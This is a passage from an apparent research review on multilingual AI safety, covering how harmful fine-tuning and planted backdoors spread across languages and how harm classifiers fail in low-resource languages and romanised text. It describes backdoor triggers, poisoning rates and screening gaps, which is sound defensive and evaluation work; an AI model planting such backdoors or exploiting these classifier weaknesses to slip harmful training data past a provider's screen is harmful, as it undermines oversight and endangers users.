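The evidence for a shared refusal mechanism is weaker in languages with less text than Bengali or Hindi. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looks in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for the internal signal that accompanies refusals in English. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of that signal.

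The same study found that a literal translation of a harmful prompt and a version adapted to local culture had nearly identical internal representations, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means they point in the same direction). It concludes that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusals. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because two Twi prompts might also have similar representations if the model encodes little more than the fact that both are in Twi.

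Harm may spread less far from languages in which a model already answers harmful requests. If a model refuses such requests in Bengali, training it to answer them has to overcome those refusals, which may also weaken its refusals in English. A model that already answers harmful requests in Twi has less to overcome, so training on harmful Twi data might leave its English refusals largely intact. This is a guess, because the study measured how models respond to prompts, not what they learn from training. But it is a reason not to assume that results for Bengali apply to Twi.

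*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, trained to separate harmful from harmless requests in English and then applied to nine other languages. The probe transferred well on easy cases. When the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, its AUROC dropped by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. A model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them may therefore spread between languages less readily than the loss of refusals does.

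Developers can deliberately strengthen the connection between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training a model on harmful requests paired with correct responses, in both a high-resource language and translation, while concentrating the changes on pathways the languages share. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest average attack success rate on both models tested. The result supports the idea of shared pathways, but the method needs translated safety examples in each target language, so it doesn't show that refusals would carry over to those languages without such examples.

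### Backdoors that spread and backdoors that don't

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The harmful fine-tuning described so far weakens refusals that a model already has in many languages. A backdoor instead adds a new link between a trigger and a response, and it spreads only if that link also works in languages where it wasn't trained. Evidence about how far one kind of harm spreads therefore may not apply to the other.

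*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors can spread widely across languages. The researchers trained the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 60,000 examples split equally among twelve European and Asian languages. In one set of runs, they altered a fifth of the examples in a single language (1.7% of all the data) so that a trigger would make the model produce a hateful sentence. The backdoor almost always worked in the altered language, but it spread to many others only from some languages. When the researchers altered examples in both Portuguese and Vietnamese, the backdoor worked in 71.3% of tests on average across the twelve languages, and in over 98% of tests in several of them, including English.

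The effect was stronger still in OpenAI's models. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on data in a single language, again altering a fifth of it, so that a trigger made the model refuse reasonable requests. After training in Chinese, the backdoor worked in an average of 88.7% of tests across twelve languages in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99.7% in GPT-4o, the more capable model. However, the researchers never altered data in a clearly low-resource language. They tested Yoruba only as a language of reply. When they gave GPT-4o an instruction in French and asked for a response in Yoruba, the backdoor worked 95.7% of the time.

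In 2026, Li and colleagues ran a simplified version of the test on three smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on 6,000 examples in English, Chinese and French, and inserted a brand name into 200 of the answers in one language, either English or Chinese. They tried two ways of inserting it and tested each model in the two unaltered languages, which gave 24 combinations. The brand name never appeared in the models' answers. With 300 tests per combination, a true rate above about 1% would probably have shown up.

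These zeros weaken the earlier result less than they appear to. In Llama-3.2-3B, the English version worked in only about 1% of tests in English, so there was hardly any effect to spread. The Chinese version worked much better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is more informative. Li and colleagues also don't describe a trigger. If there was none, a model that had learned the data perfectly would have used the brand name in only about a tenth of its answers in the altered language.

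The two experiments used similar training settings, including three passes over the data, so the training method is unlikely to explain the difference. But He and colleagues used larger models and altered 1,000 examples in a language, compared with 200 for Li and colleagues. In BLOOM itself, backdoors spread more easily as the model grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The re-test is a good reason not to apply the GPT-4o results to a 3-billion-parameter model, but it is not a reason to doubt them for GPT-4o.

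Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, planted backdoors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by altering 3.3% of their data. The models learned to rate the toxicity of text, and the trigger made them label neutral sentences as toxic. These are the shares of tests in which the backdoor worked:

| Altered language → test language | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 7B |
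|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi → Hindi | 86.6% | 63.8% | 86.6% |
| Hindi → English | 0.8% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| English → Hindi | 0.6% | 3.0% | 92.6% |
| Spanish → English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 98.8% |

In Aya, almost nothing spread between languages. In Gemma, the backdoor spread easily from English to Hindi and from Spanish to English, but not from Hindi to English, even though the model had learned it well in Hindi. Harm that spreads from English to another language may therefore not spread from that language to English. This is a serious gap in the evidence from GPT-4o, where the altered data was in French or Chinese.

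Poppi and colleagues also used Llama-3.1, which makes the two results easier to compare. When they trained it on harmful answers in Hindi, its violation rate rose across languages. Beniwal and colleagues' Hindi backdoor worked in English in fewer than one test in twenty. The experiments differ in other ways, such as the task and the share of harmful data, but the contrast fits the idea that the weakening of existing refusals spreads across languages more easily than a newly learned association. If so, a gap in screening one language is more likely to affect the whole model through lost refusals than through a backdoor. The risk from backdoors depends heavily on the model and the pair of languages.

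### Newer models

Newer models have replaced Qwen-2, Llama-3.1, BLOOM and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some of them are much safer to begin with. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests a range of open models on harmful prompts translated into many languages. In Bengali, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer ranged from 0.2% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 25.1% for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, whose rate in Chinese was only 3.0%. Poppi and colleagues started from about 9% in Bengali, but they used different prompts and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

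A low violation rate before fine-tuning also does little to protect a model from its effects. Qwen-2's violation rate in English, for example, rose from 0.0%. The later models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned lost their refusals too, but that result doesn't show whether the loss spreads between languages.

For Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful data and tested it with prompts that mix languages, such as Hindi and English. Safety began to decline after as few as 50 examples. The size of the decline depended heavily on the training settings, so the same model could look fragile or fairly robust if judged from a single training run.

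The team also found that tests that label replies only as safe or harmful can overstate a model's safety. Even before fine-tuning, about 30% of Tiny Aya's replies to mixed-language prompts were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The model replied in the wrong language, translated the prompt or wrote something incoherent. A two-label test would have scored it as 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts. After fine-tuning on English, the share of confused replies was about 44% to 45%. A low violation rate in a language that a model handles badly may therefore hide a loss of refusals, which could become visible in a model that understands the prompts better.

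The research lacks a repeat of the nine-language experiment on current models, with harmful training data in languages such as Amharic or Yoruba and results for English. The closest recent work, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), used harmless data and found that changes in safety depend on both the training language and the test language.

### From a missed example to a damaged model

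For a gap in one language to damage a hosted model in every language, several things have to go wrong in turn:

1. The harm classifier labels enough of the harmful examples safe.
2. The file passes the provider's rule for whole files.
3. The model knows the language well enough to learn from the examples.
4. What it learns weakens its refusals in other languages.
5. The provider's test of the finished model misses the damage.

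Some of these conditions are hard to meet together, because the classifier has to be bad at the language while the model being trained is fairly good at it. Both are more likely to hold for languages with plenty of ordinary text but few labelled examples of harm. Bengali is a plausible case, since OpenAI's older moderation model was very weak in it and Poppi and colleagues found that harm spreads from it. But OpenAI didn't rely on that model alone, and Poppi and colleagues trained other companies' models, so the two findings don't show that both conditions hold for Bengali in a single system.

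The fifth condition is also harder to meet when refusals weaken in every language, because even an English-only test should then reveal the damage. Backdoors are an exception, because a test without the trigger will miss them in every language.

Combining a classifier's miss rate from one study with the damage measured in another can give a misleading estimate. Poppi and colleagues trained on a random selection of harmful pairs, but the pairs that get past a classifier may not be random. They may do less damage if the classifier catches the most blatant examples and misses the milder ones. If it misses harm because it can't process the language at all, the pairs it misses will be about as harmful as the rest.

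Published experiments have each tested part of the process by which harmful data in a low-resource language could pass a provider's screen and damage a model. Qi and colleagues got files of harmful examples through OpenAI's screen and damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the examples were in English. Poppi and colleagues used harmful examples in Bengali, Hindi and Tagalog, but trained open-weight models without a screen. He and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models on French and Chinese data. Because OpenAI had a guardrail against hate speech, they mainly trained the models to refuse ordinary requests, using polite refusals that contain little for a harm classifier to flag.

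A 2026 review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, also discusses fine-tuning on new languages as a way to attack models, but the study it relies on for this used only harmless data. Poppi and colleagues recommend filtering out harmful data in all languages before fine-tuning, though they didn't test a filter.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without access to a commercial service. They would pass harmful and harmless examples in Bengali or Amharic through a real harm classifier, train an open-weight model only on the examples that passed, and compare it with a copy trained on the harmless examples alone. Testing both models in English and in the training language would show how much damage the harmful examples the classifier missed had done, and how far it spread.

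## Measuring a classifier in each language

A harm classifier's good score in English is a poor guide to how many harmful examples it will miss in Bengali or Amharic. Several groups have tested classifiers language by language. In African languages, many guard models barely beat guessing, while general-purpose models usually did better. In Bengali, three guard models missed between 30% and 57% of unsafe prompts. Almost all of these tests use chat prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a classifier would screen training pairs.

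### Translating an English test set

The cheapest way to test a classifier in a new language is to machine-translate an English test set that people have already labelled. The content stays the same, so a fall in the score must come from the new language or from the translation. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested four guard models this way. They put three English test sets through Google Translate and added four sets that were already multilingual. These are the F1 scores of one of the four, Aegis-Defensive:

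| Test set | English | Chinese, German, Russian | Arabic, Korean, Indonesian | Bengali, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

The score fell at each lower level of language resources. The proportional drop was smallest on Aegis, perhaps because the developers had trained the model on data from the same source. Another guard model, MD-Judge, scored 84.6 on Aegis in English but averaged 35.3 in the other languages.

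If a test set contains only harmful prompts, a classifier can raise its score by flagging more of everything. XSafety is a multilingual set of this kind, and Aegis-Defensive scored higher on it outside English (an F1 of 73.1) than in English (67.6). On the Aegis set, which also has safe prompts, the same model wrongly flagged a large share of the safe ones in low-resource languages.

### AfriGuard's ten languages

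Newer guard models have replaced those four, but many still do badly in African languages. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues built a test in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with 982 to 1,000 prompts in each. They first had Grok 3, a language model from xAI, write scenarios in English set in countries where people speak these languages. In one, fraudsters pose as aid agencies helping refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

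For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts. In the Goma scenario, a safe prompt asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Google Translate translated the prompts into the African languages, and native speakers checked and corrected the translations. Three native speakers per language labelled each prompt safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 98.8% of the prompts.

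The study measures performance with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for unsafe and safe prompts in proportion to the number of each. When the two groups are the same size, labeling prompts by coin toss scores about 50%, and calling everything safe scores 33%. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

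General-purpose models did better when simply asked whether a prompt was safe. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which had extra training on African languages, averaged 90.6%. Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, scored 75.5%. Commercial models also generally scored well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

Guard models with similar scores could fail in opposite ways. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, and the others mostly by flagging harmless text. A provider using Llama Guard on Hausa data would probably get few complaints from customers and might wrongly conclude that the screen was working.

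Naming the type of harm was harder than detecting it. When models had to choose among ten categories, the best averaged an F1 of 54% in the African languages, and no guard model exceeded 33%. In these languages, a message telling a customer what kind of harm a file contained could easily be wrong.

#### What the English scores add

Grok 3 wrote the prompts in English, and the African-language versions are translations of them. The English score therefore shows how well a classifier could do if a provider translated customers' text perfectly into English before screening it. With real translation, this approach, called translate-then-screen, will usually score lower and can't be expected to score higher.

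The gap between the two scores also shows which classifiers translation could help. A classifier that scores 52% in Yoruba and 55% on the English originals does poorly in both languages, so translation would probably help little. It could help much more if the scores were 60% and 95%. Azime and colleagues found that the classifiers best at spotting unsafe prompts often had the larger gaps.

#### An easy test

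AfriGuard has few borderline cases. Grok 3 was instructed to produce "benign" safe prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" unsafe ones. This makes the poor scores more worrying, because the guard models failed on clear cases, but it also makes the models that did well look better than they are.

The near-perfect agreement between annotators warrants the same caution. The guidelines required them to judge the English prompt and check the translation separately, so the labels don't show how they would have judged the African-language text by itself. The project also asked teams with low agreement to review their labels, without telling them which ones were in dispute.

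The researchers trained their own 270-million-parameter classifier on AfriGuard's training prompts and extra English prompts about 40 countries. It performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The test used new scenarios, but Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, so the classifier may partly have learned how Grok 3 phrases dangerous requests. A test on text written by people would show how well it works on human writing.

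#### Garbled answers and judges that decline

Azime and colleagues also had ten models answer the prompts and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the answers. Many answers to unsafe prompts were harmless only because they were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages, against 74.1 in English. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safer than it is, as happened with Tiny Aya's confused replies to mixed-language prompts.

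Recognising refusals in training pairs poses a similar problem for a data screen. An existing multilingual refusal detector scored an F1 below 70 on this data. A detector the team trained on AfriGuard scored above 90 in both English and the African languages, again on text from the same source as its training data.

General-purpose models can also decline to judge prompts. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 71% of the unsafe prompts in African languages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 36%, compared with 5% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always answered. A screen that uses such a model needs a rule for missing verdicts, because treating them as "safe" would let harmful examples through. Flagging them would have added no false positives with Gemini, which judged every safe prompt, but Fable 5 would have wrongly flagged the 11% of safe prompts it didn't judge.

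### Judging replies against a written policy

A screen has to judge responses as well as prompts. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell when a chatbot's replies break a written policy. The test began with questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Other models then wrote one dialogue that follows each policy and one that breaks it, and Google Translate put the policies and dialogues into the African languages.

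In one example, the policy forbids presenting church ministry in Nigeria as a path to quick wealth. The chatbot first gives sensible advice but later breaks the policy by saying that starting a ministry can be "a lucrative venture".

The researchers ran each model with everything in English, with only the dialogue in an African language, and with both the dialogue and the policy in that language. These are some of the F1 scores:

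| Model | All English | African dialogue, English policy | Both African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
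| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

If about half of the dialogues break their policy, a classifier that flagged all of them would score about 67. Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score lower than that even in English. All three use fixed lists of harms that don't obviously cover bad career advice, so their low English scores probably reflect a mismatch between those lists and the policies more than poor comprehension of the text.

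The change between columns better measures the effect of language. Qwen3Guard lost more than half its score when only the dialogue changed language, even though its developers list many supported languages. Models that could read and apply the policy lost a smaller share of their scores, but even the best fell by about 11 points.

Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English than with a translated one, so a provider screening African-language data should probably leave its policy in English. Poor translation may explain part of the advantage. On an automated quality scale from 0 to 100, the Igbo dialogues averaged 92 but the Igbo policies only 43. Abdullahi and colleagues removed every item whose dialogue or policy scored below 70.

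That filter left very small samples in some languages, including 98 of 388 items in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. When everything was translated, Nyanja had the highest error rate (44%) and Swahili one of the lowest (24%). But if a single classifier got 17 of 39 items wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 59%.

### South and Southeast Asia

In Bengali, a classifier that works on the native script may fail on the same sentence in Latin letters. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, wrote 2,049 test prompts in three forms: Bengali script, romanised Bengali, and Bengali mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Because the content is identical, any difference in results comes from the form. These are the shares of unsafe prompts that three guard models labelled safe:

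| Guard model | Bengali script | Mixed languages | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

IndicGuard is a classifier built for Indian languages. In its developers' own test (*IndicGuard*, 2026), it classified about 85% of Bengali prompts correctly, but it missed twice as many unsafe prompts in romanised text as in Bengali script. An owner who tested only the native script would not see this difference.

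Six general-purpose models missed an average of 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 63.4% in romanised form, so they had no clear advantage over the guard models here, unlike in AfriGuard.

The miss rates are probably higher than they would be for harmful requests alone, because the test also counts 314 insulting or discriminatory prompts as unsafe even though they don't ask for harmful help. These make up 23% of the unsafe prompts, and a guard model could reasonably pass many of them. This doesn't explain why the miss rate jumps for romanised text, where the prompts and labels are the same.

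The general-purpose models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but this is weak evidence that they don't over-flag, because most of those prompts were shop reviews that Kabir and colleagues had reworded as customer-service requests. A complaint about a late parcel is an easier test than a safe prompt that might resemble a dangerous request, such as a medical question about overdoses.

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in seven languages used in Southeast Asia: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected the translated items and wrote other prompts. Average AUPRC, the ranking measure that OpenAI also uses, was five to six points lower than in English, with the lowest scores in Tamil and Burmese. AUPRC doesn't measure how many harmful items a classifier misses at a given cut-off, so this drop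 may be more serious than it looks next to the African results.

For some models, the subject mattered much more than the language. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 93.9 on general prompts in English and 90.4 in the Southeast Asian languages. On requests for content that encourages people to break local norms, it scored 56.7 in English and 47.4 in the regional languages. The two sets contain different shares of harmful items, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 37-point drop within English suggests that translating the text into English wouldn't fix the problem.

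A classifier that works in one language can fail in another, even a widely spoken one. On RabakBench, a safety test from Singapore, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 of 66.5% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but only 0.06% on Chinese. WildGuard fell from 78.9% on Singlish to 2.3% on Tamil. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites these results as a reason to publish scores for every language instead of an average.

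### How far to trust the test sets

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of tests, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consist entirely of text written by native speakers. Most of the rest combine native text with translated or synthetic text.

Translating a test can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. If the translation turns a harmful request into nonsense, a classifier that passes it is wrongly marked as having missed a harmful request. But machine translation tends to produce tidy, standard sentences, which may be easier to classify than the ones people write. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a safety test in twelve languages, warns that translated text draws less toxic output from models than native text does.

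Translation errors can be very common. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe's correction process, which combined language models with human editing, reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Researchers working on another test switched to a different translator because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and softened some of the rest.

Most of the safety tests also leave out informal language, with 18 of the 27 covering only the standard written form of each language. On IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, chat models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

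IndoSafety also has seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia that widely used lists of harms omit, such as regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. A provider doesn't have to ban everything that a local test counts as harmful, but it should decide deliberately which of these harms to ban, because a classifier not built to catch separatist propaganda will fail such a test in any language.

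Speakers of the language may also disagree about what is harmful. In the Southeast Asian test, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. A different choice would have changed every classifier's score.

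A classifier's scores in different languages depend partly on the test sets, and clear labels can make a low-resource language look easy. In one shared task on hate speech, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo annotators had agreed with each other far more often than the English ones, and the Bodo items were less difficult on average.

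Many tests also neglect over-flagging. According to Mustafa and Wu, only five of the 27 safety tests measure it systematically and seven ignore it. These counts are approximate because a second reviewer who scored a sample of the tests agreed with the first only 51% of the time, though their scores rarely differed by more than one point.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) show in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that measuring only false alarms can make a classifier look best in the language where it misses the most hate. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs and harmless text that resembles hate. In romanised Hindi, it wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless text, the lowest rate for any language, but missed 77.1% of the hateful statements, the highest rate.

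All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm-detection software, though they tested none of its products. Qwen3Guard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not hateful statements, so these error rates don't apply directly to fine-tuning data. Reporting only one kind of error is a problem for any classifier.

### From chat prompts to training pairs

None of these tests used a real fine-tuning file. A chat prompt has one label, but the right decision about a training example depends on the prompt and response together:

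| Prompt | Response | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | Helpful answer | Keep |
| Harmful request | Refusal | Keep |
| Harmful request | Harmful answer | Remove |
| Harmless question | Harmful answer | Remove |
| Violent message to classify | The label "violent" | Keep |

A classifier could do very well on a test that uses only prompts and still get three of these rows wrong. It would remove the refusals and the labelled messages, and keep harmful answers to innocent questions. A proper test on training pairs would need all five kinds in every language, with separate results for each.

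Much of the test data already exists. AfriGuard pairs safe prompts with helpful answers and unsafe prompts with refusals, in ten languages. A provider could use it to measure how often a screen rejects good examples, but not how often it misses harmful answers, because the dataset has none. UbuntuGuard and the Southeast Asian test both include harmful answers. The translated pairs that Poppi and colleagues used to damage models would also be a good test, because they are known to do harm in training.

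Training pairs also mix languages in ways that chat prompts don't. The prompt may be in French and the response in Yoruba, or every example may begin with the same long English instruction. If that instruction makes up most of the text, the classifier may treat the whole example as ordinary English. The test should therefore use complete examples in the format the screen will receive.

The provider also has to accept or reject whole files, and an average recall of 60% could mean that the screen catches about 60% of the harmful pairs in every file, or nearly all of them in some files and almost none in others. A tester can find out which by building trial files in one language and style, mixing a known number of harmful pairs with harmless ones, and counting how many files the screen stops.

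### A minimal test

A provider, or an organisation screening its own data, could test a classifier as follows:

1. List the languages, scripts and common mixtures in the data, and test each one separately. Romanised Hindi and Hindi in its own script count as two.
2. For each, collect at least 200 harmful pairs written by native speakers and 200 translated from a shared English set. Collect more harmless pairs than harmful ones, including refusals and text that resembles harm.
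3. Have three native speakers label the text in the language itself, without seeing the English. Keep their individual labels and calculate the results with and without the disputed items.
4. Run the classifier with the policy, format and cut-off that the real screen uses. Count missing verdicts separately.
5. For each language, report recall and the false-positive rate, with the number of items and a confidence interval. Keep native and translated items apart.
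6. Keep the test items out of all training data, and repeat the test whenever the classifier changes.

The translated items make languages easier to compare because the content is the same in each. The native items show how well the classifier handles the way people write. If it does well on the translated items but badly on the native ones, the translated test overstates how well it works on native text.

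The confidence interval shows how far chance could have affected the result. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays reliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For a recall of r measured on n harmful items, it runs between the two values of

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose a classifier catches 150 of 200 harmful pairs in Amharic. Then r is 0.75, and the formula becomes

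(0.7596 ± 0.0608) / 1.0192

which gives an interval from 0.686 to 0.805. If the test pairs are typical of what customers might upload, between 20 and 31 of every 100 harmful Amharic pairs would get past the classifier.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 50 scenarios with four pairs each, a classifier that misunderstood one scenario might miss all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between pairs from the same scenario, each group of four carries as much information as 1.6 independent pairs, because 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. The effective sample size is then 80, and the interval widens to between 0.65 and 0.83.

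Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 items per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language where the rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. In smaller tests, small gaps between languages can easily arise by chance. With ten languages, 200 items in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by 6.5 points on average.

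Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger sample because even a low rate matters in a big file. If a classifier wrongly flags 6 of 200 harmless pairs (3%), the confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so a clean file of 1,000 examples might produce anywhere from 14 to 64 flags. If it wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to between 2.1% and 4.3%. Harmless pairs are much easier to collect than harmful ones, which makes a larger sample practical.

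## Tracing why a classifier fails in a language

Testing a classifier in each language can show that it misses half the harmful text in Tamil, but not why. The fix depends on the cause, since a classifier that fails on romanised Tamil in general needs different training data from one that handles it well but misses a local slur.

The best-supported explanation for a classifier failing in a language is that its training data included too little of the language as people write it. There is weaker evidence that splitting words into fragments causes errors. Harms specific to one place are a separate problem, because a classifier can miss them even in a good English translation.

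### Too little text in pretraining

A harm classifier is built on a language model that learns from ordinary text, a stage called pretraining, before it is trained on labelled examples of harm. If the pretraining text included little Amharic, the classifier will do badly at any task in Amharic.

A classifier's owner can test whether pretraining is the cause by giving the underlying model a harmless task, such as sorting news stories by topic, in both Amharic and English. If the model is much less accurate in Amharic, that suggests pretraining is the problem. If its accuracy is similar in both languages but the classifier still misses harm in Amharic, the labelled examples are a more likely cause.

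One result from AfriGuard shows why a model needs both extra pretraining on a language and examples of harm. Azime and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen3.5, which had extra pretraining on African languages, classified prompts slightly better in those languages than in English. But it scored only 41.8% in English. After training on AfriGuard's prompts and responses, it scored 82.0% in English. The extra pretraining had apparently closed the gap between languages, but the model still needed examples of harm.

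### Words split into fragments

A tokeniser splits text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it. It uses a fixed vocabulary of strings that were common in the tokeniser's training data, so a frequent English word is often one token while a Bengali word may become many. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. For scripts that don't put spaces between words, such as Thai, bytes per token is more practical. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) uses both measures to compare English and Bengali.

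A tokeniser can fragment text into more tokens than it has characters. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bengali dialects, reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses 1.25 tokens per character of Bengali script. A classifier with that tokeniser and a 512-token limit would read only about 410 characters, so it could miss a harmful answer that follows a long prompt. An owner can check for this by counting the training examples in each language that exceed the limit.

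It is less clear that fragmentation makes a model understand text worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility with accuracy for ten models in five academic subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, but only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, so either could explain the lower accuracy.

Two other results suggest that fertility alone is a poor guide. *TokEval* (2026) found that more fragmentation was associated with worse text prediction in the 31 languages a model had trained on, but the relationship reversed across a larger set of 215 languages, most of them absent from training. In the Bengali study, writing the text in Latin letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's token count by about two thirds, yet models did worse on the Latin-letter version.

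A better test compares texts within one language. If the classifier misses heavily fragmented texts more often than others of similar length and subject, fragmentation may be part of the problem.

### Labels from machine translation

Developers often make training data for a new language by translating labelled English examples and keeping the labels. This goes wrong when the translation changes the meaning. For example, if a harmful request becomes harmless in translation but keeps its "harmful" label, the classifier learns to flag harmless text.

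*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. An automatic judge gave the translation and the English source the same label for 92.6% of items, but it labelled 6.7% of the harmful English prompts harmless after translation. Some of these may be the judge's errors, since it may recognise harm less well outside English. *CultureGuard* (2025) avoids that problem by translating the text back into English and comparing the labels of the two English versions, but the second translation can add errors.

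Adding translated training data can make a classifier worse in the target language. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a content classifier for Singapore, scored an F1 of 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench when trained only on Singlish, but 23.1 when Malay and Tamil translations of the same data were added. Singlish is full of slang and probably harder to translate than standard English, so this may be close to a worst case.

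A classifier trained on poor translations tends to do better on translated test items than on text written by native speakers. To confirm the cause, the classifier's owner can ask native speakers to relabel a few hundred training examples without seeing the original labels.

### Romanised text and mixed languages

The clearest evidence about romanised text comes from Kabir and colleagues, who trained the same small classifier on different written forms of the same Bengali prompts. These are its scores (F1 averaged over four levels of severity):

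| Trained on | Bengali script | Mixed languages | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed languages | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The classifier could recognise harm in romanised Bengali after training on enough of it, but training on Bengali script hardly helped. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports something similar for pretraining. Models pretrained on a language only in romanised text did just 0.5% to 1.3% worse on average than models pretrained on it in its own script.

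*5-Dialects-BN* concludes instead that romanisation destroys information, because models did no better when romanised text was converted back into Bengali script with fixed rules. The conversion restored only 2% to 14% of texts exactly, though, so the models were reading badly spelled Bengali. Romanisation does blur some distinctions, such as vowel length, but the small losses after suitable training suggest that lack of exposure matters more.

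Unusual spelling and typing errors could also explain poor results on real romanised messages. *Script Gap* (2025), a test of medical triage in Indian languages, controlled for this by giving five models the same messages in both scripts. Scores were still 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters. An owner can test for spelling problems separately by spelling the same romanised sentence in several common ways and checking whether the label changes.

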